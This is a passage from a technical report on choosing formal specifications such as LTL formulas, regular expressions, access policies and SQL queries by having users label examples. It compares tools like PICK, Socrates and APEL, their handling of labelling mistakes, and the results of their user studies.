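| Person | Blonde | Smiling | Leftmost |
|---|---|---|---|
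| Alice | yes | yes | no |
| Person X | no | yes | yes |
| Person Y | yes | no | no |

The user chooses which faces should stay unblurred: only Alice's, Alice's and X's, Alice's and Y's, or none of these combinations. Each option matches one of the four programs, so a single answer is enough to choose one.

Formally, a question consists of a condition on the input and several possible outcomes. Whenever the condition holds, each candidate must produce exactly one of the outcomes. Barnaby and colleagues rate a question by the share of candidates that the least helpful answer would eliminate, which amounts to the minimax branch rule with equally likely candidates. Socrates also subtracts a penalty for complexity, based on how many separate facts the question and answers mention. It builds the question in stages:

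1. For each pair of programs, find conditions under which their results must differ.
2. Combine a few of these conditions into a situation that separates as many pairs as possible.
3. Group the programs by their results and merge the groups into at most four, of similar size.
4. Describe each group by the shortest statement that separates it from the others.
5. Have GPT-4o put the question and answers into English.

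Barnaby and colleagues tested simpler versions of this procedure. When Socrates used any condition that separated two programs, the description of the situation was about a third shorter, but it asked twice as many questions. When it skipped the search for the shortest statement, the answers were almost three times as long.

They then recruited 18 computer science students to compare the questions with older methods. The students read a short description of a task and an example, had two minutes to ask about anything unclear, and answered all the tool's questions.

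| Type of task | Correct, multiple choice | Correct, labelling | Seconds, multiple choice | Seconds, labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transforming tables | 93.8% | 86.7% | 60.5 | 98.8 |
| Transforming JSON data | 77.8% | 54.1% | 59.9 | 70.5 |
| Editing images | 88.2% | 57.9% | 45.5 | 38.6 |
| Searching for images | 92.3% | 57.8% | 25.6 | 21.2 |
| All | 88.5% | 64.1% | 48.2 | 55.9 |

The overall difference in accuracy was large and very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in time was statistically significant only for tables.

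However, the students in this study labelled tables by typing the correct output and images by identifying the relevant objects in a photo, where they often missed some. They weren't accepting or rejecting a proposed answer. Prasad and colleagues argue that recognising a right answer is generally easier than producing one, which would favour accept-or-reject questions, as well as multiple choice, over this kind of labelling. The study therefore doesn't show that multiple choice is more accurate than the accept-or-reject questions used in PICK and ARTEMIS.

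When a simulated user answered every question correctly, Socrates found the right program in all 157 tasks. The older methods succeeded in about 77% of the table and JSON tasks and 85.5% of the image tasks. They did worse mostly because they compared programs on a fixed collection of inputs and stopped when the remaining programs agreed on all of them, even if those programs differed on other inputs.

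Multiple choice is most useful when no yes-or-no question divides the candidates evenly. With the eight candidates that each require the blue light to first come on in a different state, a user answering yes-or-no questions might have to reject seven traces. A question with four options, each covering two states, leaves two candidates, and the user can choose between them with one more question.

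The options can hide mistakes that a complete example would reveal. In another example from Barnaby and colleagues, three programs add the first two columns of a table and put the sum in a new column, differing only in which rows they remove. The question describes a table with two rows, and the options state only how many rows remain and what is in the first cell, not what is in the new column. A user who wanted the product of the columns could answer correctly without learning that all three programs compute the sum. Showing the finished table would give the user a chance to notice.

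### Restating the candidates in English

A tool could also describe each candidate in English and ask which description is right. A description covers the whole rule, whereas a label covers only one case. Someone choosing between "the first time the limit is exceeded" and "every time the limit is exceeded" sees the difference immediately, and may notice a missing condition that none of the examples covered. The tool also doesn't need a solver to produce the descriptions.

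But a sentence can be as ambiguous as the original requirement. Greenman and colleagues noticed that students could translate `r U g` as "Red is on until Green is on" without showing much about what they understood, because the sentence fits LTL's meaning of "until" and both of the common misreadings.

| Trace | LTL's meaning | Green may never come on | Red must go off when green comes on |
|---|---|---|---|
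| Red for ever | reject | accept | reject |
| Red, then red and green for ever | accept | accept | reject |
| Red, then green alone for ever | accept | accept | accept |

Users who approve the sentence may have any of the three meanings in mind, whereas the first two traces are enough to tell the meanings apart. A more precise restatement would be "Green comes on at some point. Red stays on at least until then and may stay on afterwards." But a user who must compare several long sentences like this has to read specifications closely again.

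The translation may also be wrong. Even the researchers in Greenman and colleagues' study explained formulas incorrectly 15% of the time. A language model could describe `r → F b` as "when red is on, blue is on then or later", which many people would take to mean `G(r → F b)`. If the tool gives both candidates that description, it hides the difference the user needs to see.

Socrates has a version of this risk, because nothing formally checks GPT-4o's translation of its questions. Barnaby and colleagues consider the risk negligible because the logic uses a small vocabulary of simple facts. Their view is more plausible for "the table has two rows" than for nested temporal operators. PICK keeps the descriptions that language models supply with their candidates, but Prasad and colleagues warn that these descriptions may not be reliable.

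A tool could sensibly show each restatement with an example from the solver on which the candidates differ, and use only the label on the example to eliminate candidates. A poor restatement could still influence the user, but it couldn't change which candidates accept the example.

### Who should judge the examples

Kaleeswaran and colleagues also surveyed 41 automotive engineers at Bosch. The engineers found formal notation difficult to understand and had trouble identifying inconsistent specifications, but most believed formal verification could make their systems safer. Such engineers know how a car should behave, and concrete examples let them use that knowledge without learning LTL.

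Specialists in formal methods are usually good at reading traces but may not know the system's domain. The researchers in Greenman and colleagues' study rarely misjudged a trace, but they had a formula to compare it with. A specialist who labels traces for a medical ventilator has only the requirement's wording, and may not know which of several reasonable readings is safe for the patient. Someone responsible for the ventilator should choose among those readings, because the choice is a medical and engineering decision.

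Specialists are still needed to prepare the questions. Approving ARTEMIS's division of a requirement, for example, takes some familiarity with the structured language. Mendoza and colleagues show one division that leaves out the conditions on the pilot and the system, and another with the fragment "and the system", which fits none of the language's fields. Domain experts can spot the missing conditions but may not see why the fragment is unusable. Specialists can also tell whether the language can express a requirement at all. Students in Greenman and colleagues' first round claimed four times that LTL could not express a sentence, and were wrong each time.

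If possible, the specialist and the expert should go through the first few examples together. The specialist can explain what the loop in a trace means and which conditions the tool has left out, then check that the expert's reasons for accepting or rejecting a trace are about the system rather than the way the trace is drawn. The expert can then label the remaining examples alone.

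## Turning fallible answers into a choice

Even an expert who understands every trace will sometimes overlook a detail or press the wrong button. Most of the tools described so far have no protection against such mistakes because they use strict elimination, which discards every candidate whose verdict differs from the label after each answer. If one of the candidates expresses the intended property, its verdict always matches the correct label, so any wrong label removes it.

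Suppose the user of the light panel wants `G(r → F b)`, and the tool shows a panel that is dark, then red for a moment, then dark forever. The user accepts this trace by mistake. Of the three candidates from the first section, only `r → F b` accepts it, so the tool returns the wrong formula after one question, without warning.

### How quickly mistakes add up

If a user has a 10% chance of mislabeling each example, independently of the others, the intended candidate survives n labels with probability 0.9<sup>n</sup>. The table shows the chance of eliminating it with one label per question and with the majority of three labels.

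| Questions | One label each | Majority of three labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 3 | 27% | 8% |
| 11 | 69% | 27% |

ARTEMIS needed at most eleven questions in its simulated trials, where the user never made a mistake. Monty asks only one question, but a wrong answer could make it select the wrong finalist. Liu and colleagues' results don't reflect this risk because an oracle gave the answers.

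The majority of three labels is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. Over three questions, the chance of at least one wrong majority is 1 − 0.972³, or about 8%. Majority voting requires nine labels instead of three.

Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, works out how many repetitions are enough. If the tool needs n questions, each label is wrong with probability α, and the acceptable risk of failure is δ, his guarantee holds with R labels per question, where:

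R ≥ ln(n/δ) / (1/2 − α)²

For three questions, a 10% error rate and a 5% risk, the formula gives 26 labels per question. This is very cautious, since a direct calculation shows that five are enough. But the formula does show that longer sessions need more repetitions of every question, and that the number rises steeply as the error rate approaches 50%.

### When asking again doesn't help

Repeating a question helps only if the user might answer differently the second time. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) describes errors as persistent when the same question always gets the same answer. A user who misunderstands the pictures of traces makes errors of this kind. Someone who doesn't know that the last state repeats may see "nothing lit, then red for ever" and think the recording stops there. They then accept the trace because they think the blue light could still come on later. If the tool asks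 three times and takes the majority answer, it will still be wrong.

Different examples can produce the same mistake, because this user will misjudge any trace that ends in a repeating red light. A second person helps only if they don't share the misunderstanding. Changing the presentation, for instance by drawing the last state several times, may be more useful.

*Optimal Decision Tree and Adaptive Submodular Ranking with Noisy Outcomes* (2023) notes that repeating a question does not correct persistent errors, and offers an alternative. For each candidate, an example is marked accept, reject or star. A star means that the user might give either answer if that candidate is the right one, so the tool keeps the candidate whatever the user answers. A tool for LTL could mark traces that end in a repeating red light with a star for `G(r → F b)`, then use clearer traces to separate the candidates.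 This requires knowing in advance which examples people misjudge, which research on misconceptions can only partly supply.

### Votes instead of elimination

PICK tolerates a single mistake by keeping two scores for each candidate. Prasad and colleagues apply every label to all the candidates, not just the ones the example was meant to separate:

- If the user accepts an example, each candidate that accepts it gets an upvote and each candidate that rejects it gets a downvote.
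- If the user rejects an example, each candidate that accepts it gets a downvote. The others get nothing.
- Two downvotes eliminate a candidate.
- PICK selects the last remaining candidate only if it has at least one upvote.

The paper's sample run starts with the request "Unix filepaths" and four candidate regular expressions, R1 to R4. The table gives each candidate's upvotes and downvotes after each label.

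| Path | Label | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/a/a` | accept | 1 up, 0 down | 0 up, 1 down | 0 up, 1 down | 1 up, 0 down |
| `../a/` | accept | 1 up, 1 down | 1 up, 1 down | 0 up, 2 down | 2 up, 0 down |
| `/a` | accept | 2 up, 1 down | 1 up, 2 down | 0 up, 3 down | 3 up, 0 down |
| `//` | reject | 2 up, 2 down | 1 up, 2 down | 0 up, 3 down | 3 up, 0 down |

The second label eliminates R3, the third eliminates R2 and the fourth eliminates R1. Only R4 is left, and it has three upvotes, so PICK selects it. Strict elimination would have reached R4 after two labels, because only R4 accepts both `/a/a` and `../a/`.

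The extra labels matter if the user makes a mistake. Suppose the user wants R4 but rejects `/a/a`. Strict elimination discards R1 and R4, then returns R2 after the user accepts `../a/`. PICK gives R4 one downvote but keeps it. If the user then correctly accepts `../a/` and `/a`, R1 and R3 reach two downvotes and R2 has one. A fourth label, if correct and on a path that separates R2 from R4, eliminates R2, and PICK selects R4.

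A second mistake would eliminate R4. Each wrong label gives the intended candidate one downvote, and correct labels give it none, so its downvotes equal the number of mistakes the user has made and not corrected. If each label independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least two mistakes is 3% in three labels, 19% in eight and 49% in sixteen. A fixed threshold of two downvotes therefore protects short sessions much better than long ones.

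### Why a candidate needs an upvote

If a rejected example also gave upvotes, a candidate could win just because the user disliked its rivals. In the date example from the second section, the user wants the day first, but both candidates put the month first. P allows 31 days in every month, and Q allows only the days that each month has. The user rejects 02-30-2026 and 04-31-2026, which gives P two downvotes and eliminates it. Q also rejects both strings, but it does so because February 30 and April 31 don't exist, while the user rejects them because the month comes first.

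Because Q has no upvotes, PICK continues and looks for a string that Q accepts and one that Q rejects. If PICK shows 12-25-2026 and 25-12-2026, the user rejects the first and accepts the second. Q gets a downvote for each answer, and no candidate remains.

This check depends on which strings the tool shows. If it shows 12-12-2026, the user accepts that string, and Q gets the one upvote it needs. Prasad and colleagues required four upvotes in their user studies, so one such coincidence would not have been enough. Requiring more upvotes means the user has to label more examples, but it also means the user has approved several examples that the chosen specification accepts.

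### Choosing the thresholds

Prasad and colleagues chose the threshold of two downvotes after pilot studies with regular expressions. With a threshold of one, large shares of participants eliminated every candidate. Raising it to two reduced these shares by an average of 27%, ranging from 4% to 52% across problems, though it is unclear whether these are percentage points.

The direction of the effect is expected, because under strict elimination one wrong label removes the intended candidate and later correct labels remove the rest. Its size is less certain because each pilot had about ten participants and the researchers revised the instructions and problems between rounds. Fewer empty results are an improvement only if the set contains the intended candidate, since otherwise eliminating everything is the correct outcome.

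The patterns `a*` and `a+` differ only on the empty string. If the user rejects it, `a*` gets one downvote, and every other string affects both patterns equally. With a fixed threshold of two, PICK might never be able to choose between them. When there are fewer distinguishing examples than the threshold requires, PICK therefore lowers the threshold to the number available.

`a*` and `a+` differ only on the empty string, so a single label decides between them and the protection against a slip is lost. The same would happen with two access-control policies that differ on only one request. A tool could warn the user that the choice depends on this one answer and ask for confirmation, which would catch a slip but not a misconception.

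Users can also adjust PICK's thresholds. Someone who will deploy the result may label more carefully than a paid participant, but may also want more evidence.

### Updating probabilities

Bayesian updating also keeps candidates that a label contradicts, but it lowers their probability instead of counting votes. After each label, the tool multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability that the user would give that label if the candidate were right. With an assumed error rate of 10%, the factor is 0.9 for candidates that agree with the label and 0.1 for those that disagree. The tool then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

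In the light panel example, the starting probabilities from the section on choosing examples are 60% for A, `G(r → F b)`; 30% for B, `r → F b`; and 10% for C, `G(X r → (X b ∨ F b))`. The user wants A and should reject all four traces below, but accepts the first by mistake.

| Trace | Label | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Blue, then red, then dark for ever | accept | 14% | 64% | 21% |
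| All dark, then red, then dark for ever | reject | 33% | 17% | 50% |
| Red, then dark for ever | reject | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Dark, then blue, then red, then dark for ever | reject | 93% | 5% | 2% |

After three labels, each candidate conflicts with exactly one label, so the probabilities are back where they started. The fourth label conflicts with both B and C and raises A to 93%. Strict elimination would have discarded A at the first label and returned C after the second. Under PICK's rules, the fourth label would eliminate B and C, but A would still have no upvotes, so the tool would have to show at least one trace that A accepts.

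The higher the assumed error rate, the more labels the tool needs to become confident in a candidate. If two candidates start out equally likely, two labels favouring one of them make it more than 95% probable at an assumed rate of 10%, but at 30% it takes four. Nowak's analysis requires the assumed rate to be at least as high as the real one, because otherwise each mistaken label gets too much weight. Overestimating the user's error rate is therefore safer, though it means asking a few more questions.

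Nowak proves that the number of questions needed can grow with only the logarithm of the number of candidates even when some answers are wrong, as in the best case without mistakes. The result holds for suitable candidates when the questions are chosen partly at random. His bound for repeating each question and taking the majority answer grows faster. Both results assume that errors are independent.

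### Bayesian updating with real people

*Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) tested Bayesian updating on database queries. Its tool, APEL, gets candidate SQL queries from Codex, then shows people a tiny database and asks which result is right.

One request is for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A faulty query lists the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, then returns the names on both lists. APEL can expose this error with a database in which Alice Jones owns a dog and Alice Smith owns a cat. The faulty query returns Alice, but no student called Alice owns both, so someone who reads the database correctly will choose a result without Alice.

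Eleven university students with no SQL experience answered questions about 240 requests. APEL modeled each student as answering correctly 70% of the time and otherwise choosing at random. Each student answered up to three questions per request, but the questions ended early if a candidate's probability exceeded 90%. On average, 2.5 students worked on each request. APEL selected each student's questions without using the others' answers, then combined all the answers at the end.

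The students chose the right result 72% of the time. APEL's final query was correct for 75% of the requests, compared with 59% for Codex's most frequent query and 75% for the queries that database experts had written. The candidates included a correct query for 88% of the requests, so APEL failed to choose an available correct query for about 13%. This is good evidence that unreliable answers can improve a choice, although some of the final accuracy came from Codex's probabilities.

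Zhong and colleagues also replaced the fixed 70% with error rates estimated for each student and each subject area. They had no answer key, so they based the estimates on how often a student agreed with the other students and with Codex. The estimates predicted individual mistakes slightly better than a constant rate of 72% correct. But if Codex and most of the students misread a request in the same way, this method can make those students look reliable and the one student who reads it correctly look unreliable.

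Error rates also vary by question. Some of APEL's questions required adding numbers such as 170,115 and 50,456. Others were vague, such as one asking how many friends Kyle has when the database contains two students called Kyle. Zhong and colleagues suggest asking people how confident they are. A tool could then assume a higher error rate for hesitant answers, though a person with a stable misconception may still be confident.

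Misconceptions are a particular problem for Bayesian updating because the usual formula treats every label as independent evidence. At an assumed error rate of 10%, three wrong labels caused by the same misconception divide the intended candidate's odds against a rival that agrees with them by 9³ = 729. PICK avoids repeating examples while it can find new ones, but two new examples that trigger the same misconception still eliminate the right candidate.

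Probabilities can also hide the fact that no candidate is right, since they always add up to 100%. A tool could add the option "none of these", under which accept and reject are equally likely on every example. After six labels, a candidate that agrees with only three has a likelihood of 0.9³ × 0.1³, or about 0.0007. For "none of these", the likelihood is 0.5⁶, or about 0.016. If every candidate fit this badly and "none of these" started with a reasonable probability, it would become the most likely option. PICK doesn't need this option because downvotes can eliminate every candidate.

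### One candidate left, none, or no decision

When PICK ends with one supported candidate, that candidate matches the labels best of all the candidates proposed. At the usual threshold, at most one label contradicts it. If one does, the tool should show the user that example again, because either the label was a mistake or the chosen specification gives a verdict the user doesn't want.

Prasad and colleagues say that a user may eliminate every candidate because they mislabelled an example, because the language model produced no correct candidate, or because they don't have a clear idea of what they want. The scores can help tell these causes apart. A candidate with many upvotes and exactly two downvotes suggests that the user mislabelled a couple of examples, so it makes sense to check those two labels first. If every candidate has many downvotes, the correct one is more likely to be missing.

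PICK displays all the earlier labels together so that a user can spot and change one that doesn't fit. It keeps updating the scores of eliminated candidates because a corrected label may bring one back. Participants in the studies rarely changed their labels, but some did. Using questions to find errors in a person's own examples is an older idea. In *Policy by Example* (2017), Nadkarni, Jha and colleagues asked users whether a system should allow or deny particular actions on their data, then used active learning to help them correct mistakes in those examples.

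If the labels are right, the user needs new candidates and probably a clearer requirement. PICK keeps the labels and lets the user edit the original request. It sends both to the language model, then applies the labels to every new candidate. The model may still produce candidates that conflict with the labels, but these get their downvotes immediately, so the user doesn't have to label the same examples again.

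Old labels can also do harm if the user has changed their mind. If someone first excluded the Caribbean from North America but now wants to include it, their old label on Barbados will count against the candidates they want unless they change it. The tool should ask the user to review old labels whenever the meaning of the request changes, not just its wording.

The session may also fail to reach a decision because the labels conflict but never take the scores past the thresholds. If the user keeps labelling new examples that separate the remaining candidates, each label gives at least one of them a downvote. At a threshold of two, N candidates therefore need at most 2N − 1 labels before no more than one is left, compared with N − 1 for strict elimination. A longer deadlock is likely only if the thresholds are high, suitable examples run out or the user often answers "unsure". In the last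 case, the tool should stop and ask what is unclear about the requirement.

### How many labels people gave

In Prasad and colleagues' LTL study, participants labelled traces for three requirements. PICK eliminated a candidate after two downvotes and required four upvotes to select one.

| Requirement | Candidates | Median labels, correct result | Median labels, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whenever red is on, blue is on then or later | 3 | 8 | 8 |
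| Red is on for zero or more states, then off for ever | 7 | 16 | 10 |
| Red is on in exactly one state | 9 | 14 | 13 |

With perfectly balanced questions and no mistakes, strict elimination could separate these candidates with two, three and four labels. The difference comes partly from the thresholds. For the first requirement, the two rivals accept every trace that the correct formula accepts, so the four accepted traces that the correct formula needs to reach its upvote threshold don't separate the candidates. The rivals each need two downvotes, which takes at least two rejected traces. Even a perfect user therefore has to label at least six traces, and the median was eight.

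The number of labels depends on more than the number of candidates, since the requirement with nine candidates took fewer labels than the one with seven. One label can count against many candidates at once, and how often this happens depends on how much the candidates overlap. Prasad and colleagues suggest about four candidates as a default, because too many may bore or overwhelm the user.

For seven candidates, the median falls from 16 to 10 when it includes people who got the wrong result, so their sessions must usually have been shorter. Wrong labels may have ended some of these sessions early by eliminating the right candidate along with the others. A short session therefore doesn't necessarily mean the user found the task easy.

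Prasad and colleagues also question whether mathematically optimal questions are worth much when people make mistakes. Their doubt is reasonable for small sets, where much of the labeling goes toward meeting the thresholds. For hundreds of candidates, balanced questions still save many labels, which leaves fewer chances to make a mistake. A tool could use balanced questions to narrow a large set to a few candidates, then use its remaining questions to check those few. It could keep the eliminated candidates in case the user corrects a label.

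## How often people end up with the right specification

People who label examples end up with the right specification more often than people who read the candidates and choose one, but they still fail about a third of the time. The main evidence comes from studies that Prasad and colleagues ran with PICK on regular expressions, access-control policies and LTL. Across the seven regular-expression and access-control problems, participants who labelled examples got the right result 66% of the time on average, compared with 42% for those who only read the candidates.

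### How the PICK studies worked

Prasad and colleagues recruited people on Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in research. All participants had programming experience. Those in the regular-expression study had at least seen regular expressions, and those in the policy and LTL studies knew Boolean logic. The policy and LTL studies each took about 30 minutes and paid $5. Nobody who had taken part in a pilot could join the final round.

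Participants read a tutorial and followed a guided tour of PICK. For policies and LTL, they also labelled three or four practice examples with feedback, and could continue whatever their score. The regular-expression and policy studies each had three groups of 50 people:

- The control group chose from a fixed list of candidates, without labelling anything. They could also answer "none is correct" or "unsure".
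- The second group labelled examples while PICK displayed the candidates.
- The third group labelled examples without seeing the candidates.

The LTL study had one group of 50, who labelled traces without seeing any formulas.

A participant's result counted as correct if it was the candidate the researchers had identified as right. One problem had no right candidate, so the correct result there was to eliminate or refuse them all.

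### Regular expressions

Two of the four problems, abWords (words with a b in every even position) and Times (24-hour times with a leading zero), appeared earlier in this report. The target in Dates was valid dates with the month first, and none of the four candidates was correct. The target in VarNames was variable names made up of a letter or underscore followed by any number of letters, digits or underscores.

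| Problem | Choosing from a list | Labelling, list shown | Labelling, no list |
|---|---|---|---|
| abWords | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Dates | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| VarNames | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Average | 40% | 63.5% | 70% |

People in the control group missed errors when they read the patterns. On abWords, 19 of the 50 chose `((a|b)b)+`, which wrongly rejects `aba`. On Dates, 19 chose a pattern that swaps the long and short months, so it accepts 31 April and rejects 31 January. Only 13 people realised that none of the candidates was right.

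Experience with regular expressions hardly helped the control group. Members who regularly used them averaged about 44% over the four problems, and the others averaged about 39%. None of the dozen or so regular users solved both abWords and Dates.

The improvement on Dates probably overstates how much PICK helped. All four candidate patterns were faulty, so eliminating all of them counted as correct. Wrong labels tend to eliminate candidates, so a participant who labelled carelessly could have received the same credit as one who recognised the faults. A careless participant in the control group would probably have just picked a pattern, which counted as incorrect.

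On VarNames, labelling made little difference, possibly because participants rejected valid names that look odd. The correct pattern and one of the other candidates differ only on names made entirely of underscores, such as `_`. The description allows these names, but a participant who rejects two of them eliminates the correct pattern.

### Access-control policies

The policy problems were small versions of realistic rules. The Accounting problem governed who may read or edit financial and legal documents, with special conditions for documents under audit and for staff in training. Grading governed whether faculty, students and teaching assistants could view or grade assignments. Technology governed administrators' access to firewalls and servers, and let them perform privileged actions after hours only when on call.

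A language model wrote a policy for each description, and the researchers checked it and used it as the right answer. They then made three wrong versions of each policy. One allowed more requests, one allowed fewer, and one allowed some extra requests but refused others that should have been allowed.

| Problem | Choosing from a list | Labelling, list shown | Labelling, no list |
|---|---|---|---|
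| Accounting | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Grading | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Technology | 46% | 60% | 64% |
| Average | 44% | 65% | 67% |

Prasad and colleagues also noticed that the groups failed differently. Only a few people in the control group rejected every policy, and participants in each labelling group were two to four times as likely to do so. Control group participants who failed mostly ended up with a wrong policy that resembled the right one. Rejecting every policy is the safer failure, because an administrator may put a slightly wrong policy into use. The researchers had not planned this comparison and did not test it for significance.

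### Which differences are statistically reliable

There are 14 comparisons between a labelling group and a control group, two for each problem. Eight have a p-value below 0.05, the threshold that Prasad and colleagues used:

- abWords and Dates, with and without the list (all below 0.001)
- Times, without the list (0.024)
- Accounting, with the list (0.016) and without it (0.005)
- Grading, with the list (0.043)

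The paper's discussion reports no significant difference for Times, which contradicts the paper's figure for labelling without the list. Neither comparison was significant for VarNames or Technology.

Prasad and colleagues did not correct these p-values for the number of tests. If the 14 tests were independent and there were no real effects, a threshold of 0.05 would produce at least one significant result about half the time. The Bonferroni correction, which is strict, divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.0036. Only the four results for abWords and Dates fall below that. The result for Accounting without the list narrowly misses it, but would pass if the correction counted only the tests in the policy study.

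Careless elimination can help people reach the right specification on Dates, so abWords is the only problem with strong evidence of a large improvement. Still, the labelling groups did better than the control group in all 14 comparisons, so a general benefit is likely, although its size on any one problem is uncertain.

The cause of the benefit is less clear. Labelling makes a participant work through a series of cases, while someone choosing from a list can stop after a glance. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra attention rather than the choice of examples. A control group that labelled randomly chosen examples would help separate these effects. Prasad and colleagues do not report how much longer labelling took, because they could not tell whether participants were doing something else at the same time. They also don't describe assigning participants to the groups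 at random.

### Judging a specification by reading it

A newer experiment supports the finding that reading specifications is unreliable. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with a assertion, written by a language model, about the function's result. The programmers were told to assume that the function was correct and decide whether the assertion was. Each saw ten assertions, drawn from a balanced set of correct and incorrect ones.

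The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, no better than chance. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. At these rates, if half of all assertions are correct, one that a programmer approves has only a 59% chance of being correct.

One function returns the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. The incorrect assertion looks plausible, but it keeps duplicates from the first list. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], while the assertion requires [1, 1]. Someone who can't program could still see that [1] is right for these lists, and that answer would rule out the assertion. Kaufman and Murali did not test this method, so their experiment shows that reading specifications is an unreliable way to judge them, but doesn't show how well examples work.

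Explanations in English gave no overall benefit when tested. Poor explanations, which added or left out conditions, lowered accuracy compared with exact ones. They also raised average confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no explanation. This is a reason to be cautious about showing users an English version of each candidate.

Another ten developers thought aloud while judging assertions. They often compared each assertion with the documentation clause by clause, which finds missing clauses but can overlook a logical error in a clause that seems to match.

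### Showing the candidates alongside the examples

Displaying the candidates while people label can help those who read the specification language well, because they can see what each example is meant to settle. But someone who misreads the language may adjust their labels to fit the misreading, which defeats the purpose of using examples.

Prasad and colleagues found no significant difference between the two labelling groups on any of the seven problems. The group without the list did better on four, worse on two and equally well on VarNames. The largest gap was on Times, at 84% without the list and 66% with it (p = 0.065).

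This doesn't show that the list has no effect, because with 50 people in each group and about two-thirds of them succeeding, the margin of error on a difference is nearly 19 percentage points either way. The paper says at one point that showing the candidates made no difference, but later says, accurately, that the evidence doesn't establish whether it helps or hurts.

In each labelling group of the regular-expression study, 44 of the 50 participants said that the list of patterns was or would be useful, but participants didn't fully trust their own reading of it. Among those with advanced experience, 6 of the 10 who had seen the list and 2 of the 14 who hadn't would have chosen a pattern for every problem without testing it on examples. PICK lets the user decide whether to display the candidates, which is sensible until a larger study finds an effect.

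### Novices and trained people on LTL

*Eventually, Understanding*, by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, reports that the participants in the LTL study had essentially no knowledge of the logic. They labelled traces of the light panel for three requirements and arrived at the right formula in 84 of 150 cases (56.0%). In the two earlier studies of misconceptions, people trained in LTL wrote a correct formula for the same requirements 43.3% and 44.0% of the time.

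The results vary much more from one requirement to the next. In the data published with the paper, Prasad and colleagues compare the groups by odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means that the novices had better odds of success (successes divided by failures) than the trained people.

| Requirement | Compared with the 2022 study | Compared with the 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
| Red is on in exactly one state | 6.27 (p < 0.001) | 6.38 (p < 0.001) |
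| Red is on for zero or more states, then off for ever | 1.64 (p = 0.245) | 1.18 (p = 0.830) |
| Whenever red is on, blue is on then or later | 0.47 (p = 0.073) | 0.64 (p = 0.388) |

The novices' overall lead comes mostly from the first requirement. They did worse than both trained groups on the third requirement, though chance could explain the difference.

This pattern may arise because the requirements differ in how hard they are to write and to judge. A correct formula for the first requirement, `¬r U (r ∧ X G ¬r)`, takes some skill to construct, but to judge a trace, a person only has to count the states with a red light and check that none of them repeats. The third requirement has a short, familiar formula, `G(r → F b)`, but its traces are harder to judge because the person has to follow every red light into the repeating part and accept traces in which red never comes on.

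Prasad and colleagues also tested whether the novices were at most 10 percentage points worse than the trained people, a margin they considered too small to matter in practice. With all three requirements combined, the novices passed this test against both earlier studies. They also passed against both on the first requirement alone, but against only the 2022 study on the second. The result for the third was inconclusive. The combined test also treats the 150 results as independent, although they came from 50 people, so it makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

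A more serious problem is that the two groups did different tasks. The trained people wrote a formula from scratch, while the novices labelled traces to choose among three, seven or nine candidates that always included the right one. The results therefore can't show that novices with PICK understand requirements better than trained people do. For a fair comparison, the trained people would have to choose from the same candidates or label the same traces.

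The candidates were realistic in that they were answers trained people had given in the earlier studies. Prasad and colleagues argue that a language model trained on such people's writing could plausibly make the same mistakes, and that users could plausibly accept them. But a model may also fail to include the right formula among its candidates. If that happened for one requirement in five, and people still chose correctly 56% of the time when the right formula was available, overall success would fall to about 45%.

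Even fairly accurate labelling can lead to a success rate as low as 56%. PICK eliminates a candidate after two contradicting labels, so someone who mislabels 15% of traces at random has only a 54% chance of keeping the right formula through ten labels. Modestly more accurate labelling could therefore raise the success rate considerably.

### Whose meaning counted as correct

In all three studies, the researchers wrote the description and decided which candidate matched it. In the regular-expression study, they told participants to follow the description and not their own intuitive interpretation. The results therefore measure how well people recover someone else's reading of a description. A real user starts with their own intention and tries to express it in a description.

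Choosing a specification for real use could be easier or harder than it was in the studies. Someone who needs a policy for their own department knows the situation and has a reason to be careful, whereas the participants had no stake in the result. But real requests are often vaguer than the problem descriptions in the studies, which had been through several rounds of clarification. After each session, participants explained the labels that differed from the researchers' answers, and during the pilots these comments sometimes led to changes in the problems.

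Prasad and colleagues deliberately left out badly worded requests. They reasoned that a deliberately vague sentence might mean nothing to participants, and that it would be unclear what to count as success. The concern about scoring is fair, but the study therefore did not test the situation in which PICK seems most useful, where one sentence has several reasonable meanings. An experiment could test this by giving participants different intentions before showing them all the same vague sentence. Half could see a calendar that writes the day first and half one that writes the month first, and all would then ask for "a regular expression for dates". The researchers would then know the right answer for each participant in advance.

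Another objection is that the problems were small. Prasad and colleagues reply that they kept them small to give the control group a realistic chance, and they expect larger policies to favour PICK because nobody will carefully read several policies of hundreds of lines. They are probably right about reading, but a larger policy usually comes with more requirements, which the person labelling a request has to keep in mind, so labelling may also become less accurate.

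Another objection is that participants may have used language models to answer. The researchers presented the LTL traces as images, and did the same with the control group's policies after short completion times in testing suggested copying. They add that the case for PICK would be stronger if people had help from a model and still made this many errors. That is true for the control group, but if labellers had help, their results would be weaker evidence of how well people judge examples.

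Prasad and colleagues also accept that software for navigating policies might have helped the people who read them. They did not compare PICK with other tools that use examples because, they say, such tools divide the work between user and machine differently. The studies therefore support labelling over unaided reading, but don't show that PICK is better than LtlTalk, ARTEMIS or any other way of choosing and presenting examples.

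### Database queries and generated tests

APEL, the tool that combines people's answers by Bayesian updating, provides independent evidence from database queries. Its overall accuracy was 75%, which Zhong and colleagues break down by the difficulty of the request.

| Difficulty | Codex's most frequent query | APEL with students | Experts' queries | Correct query among the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
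| Easy | 78% | 83% | 93% | 91% |
| Medium | 65% | 80% | 78% | 91% |
| Hard | 43% | 73% | 63% | 92% |
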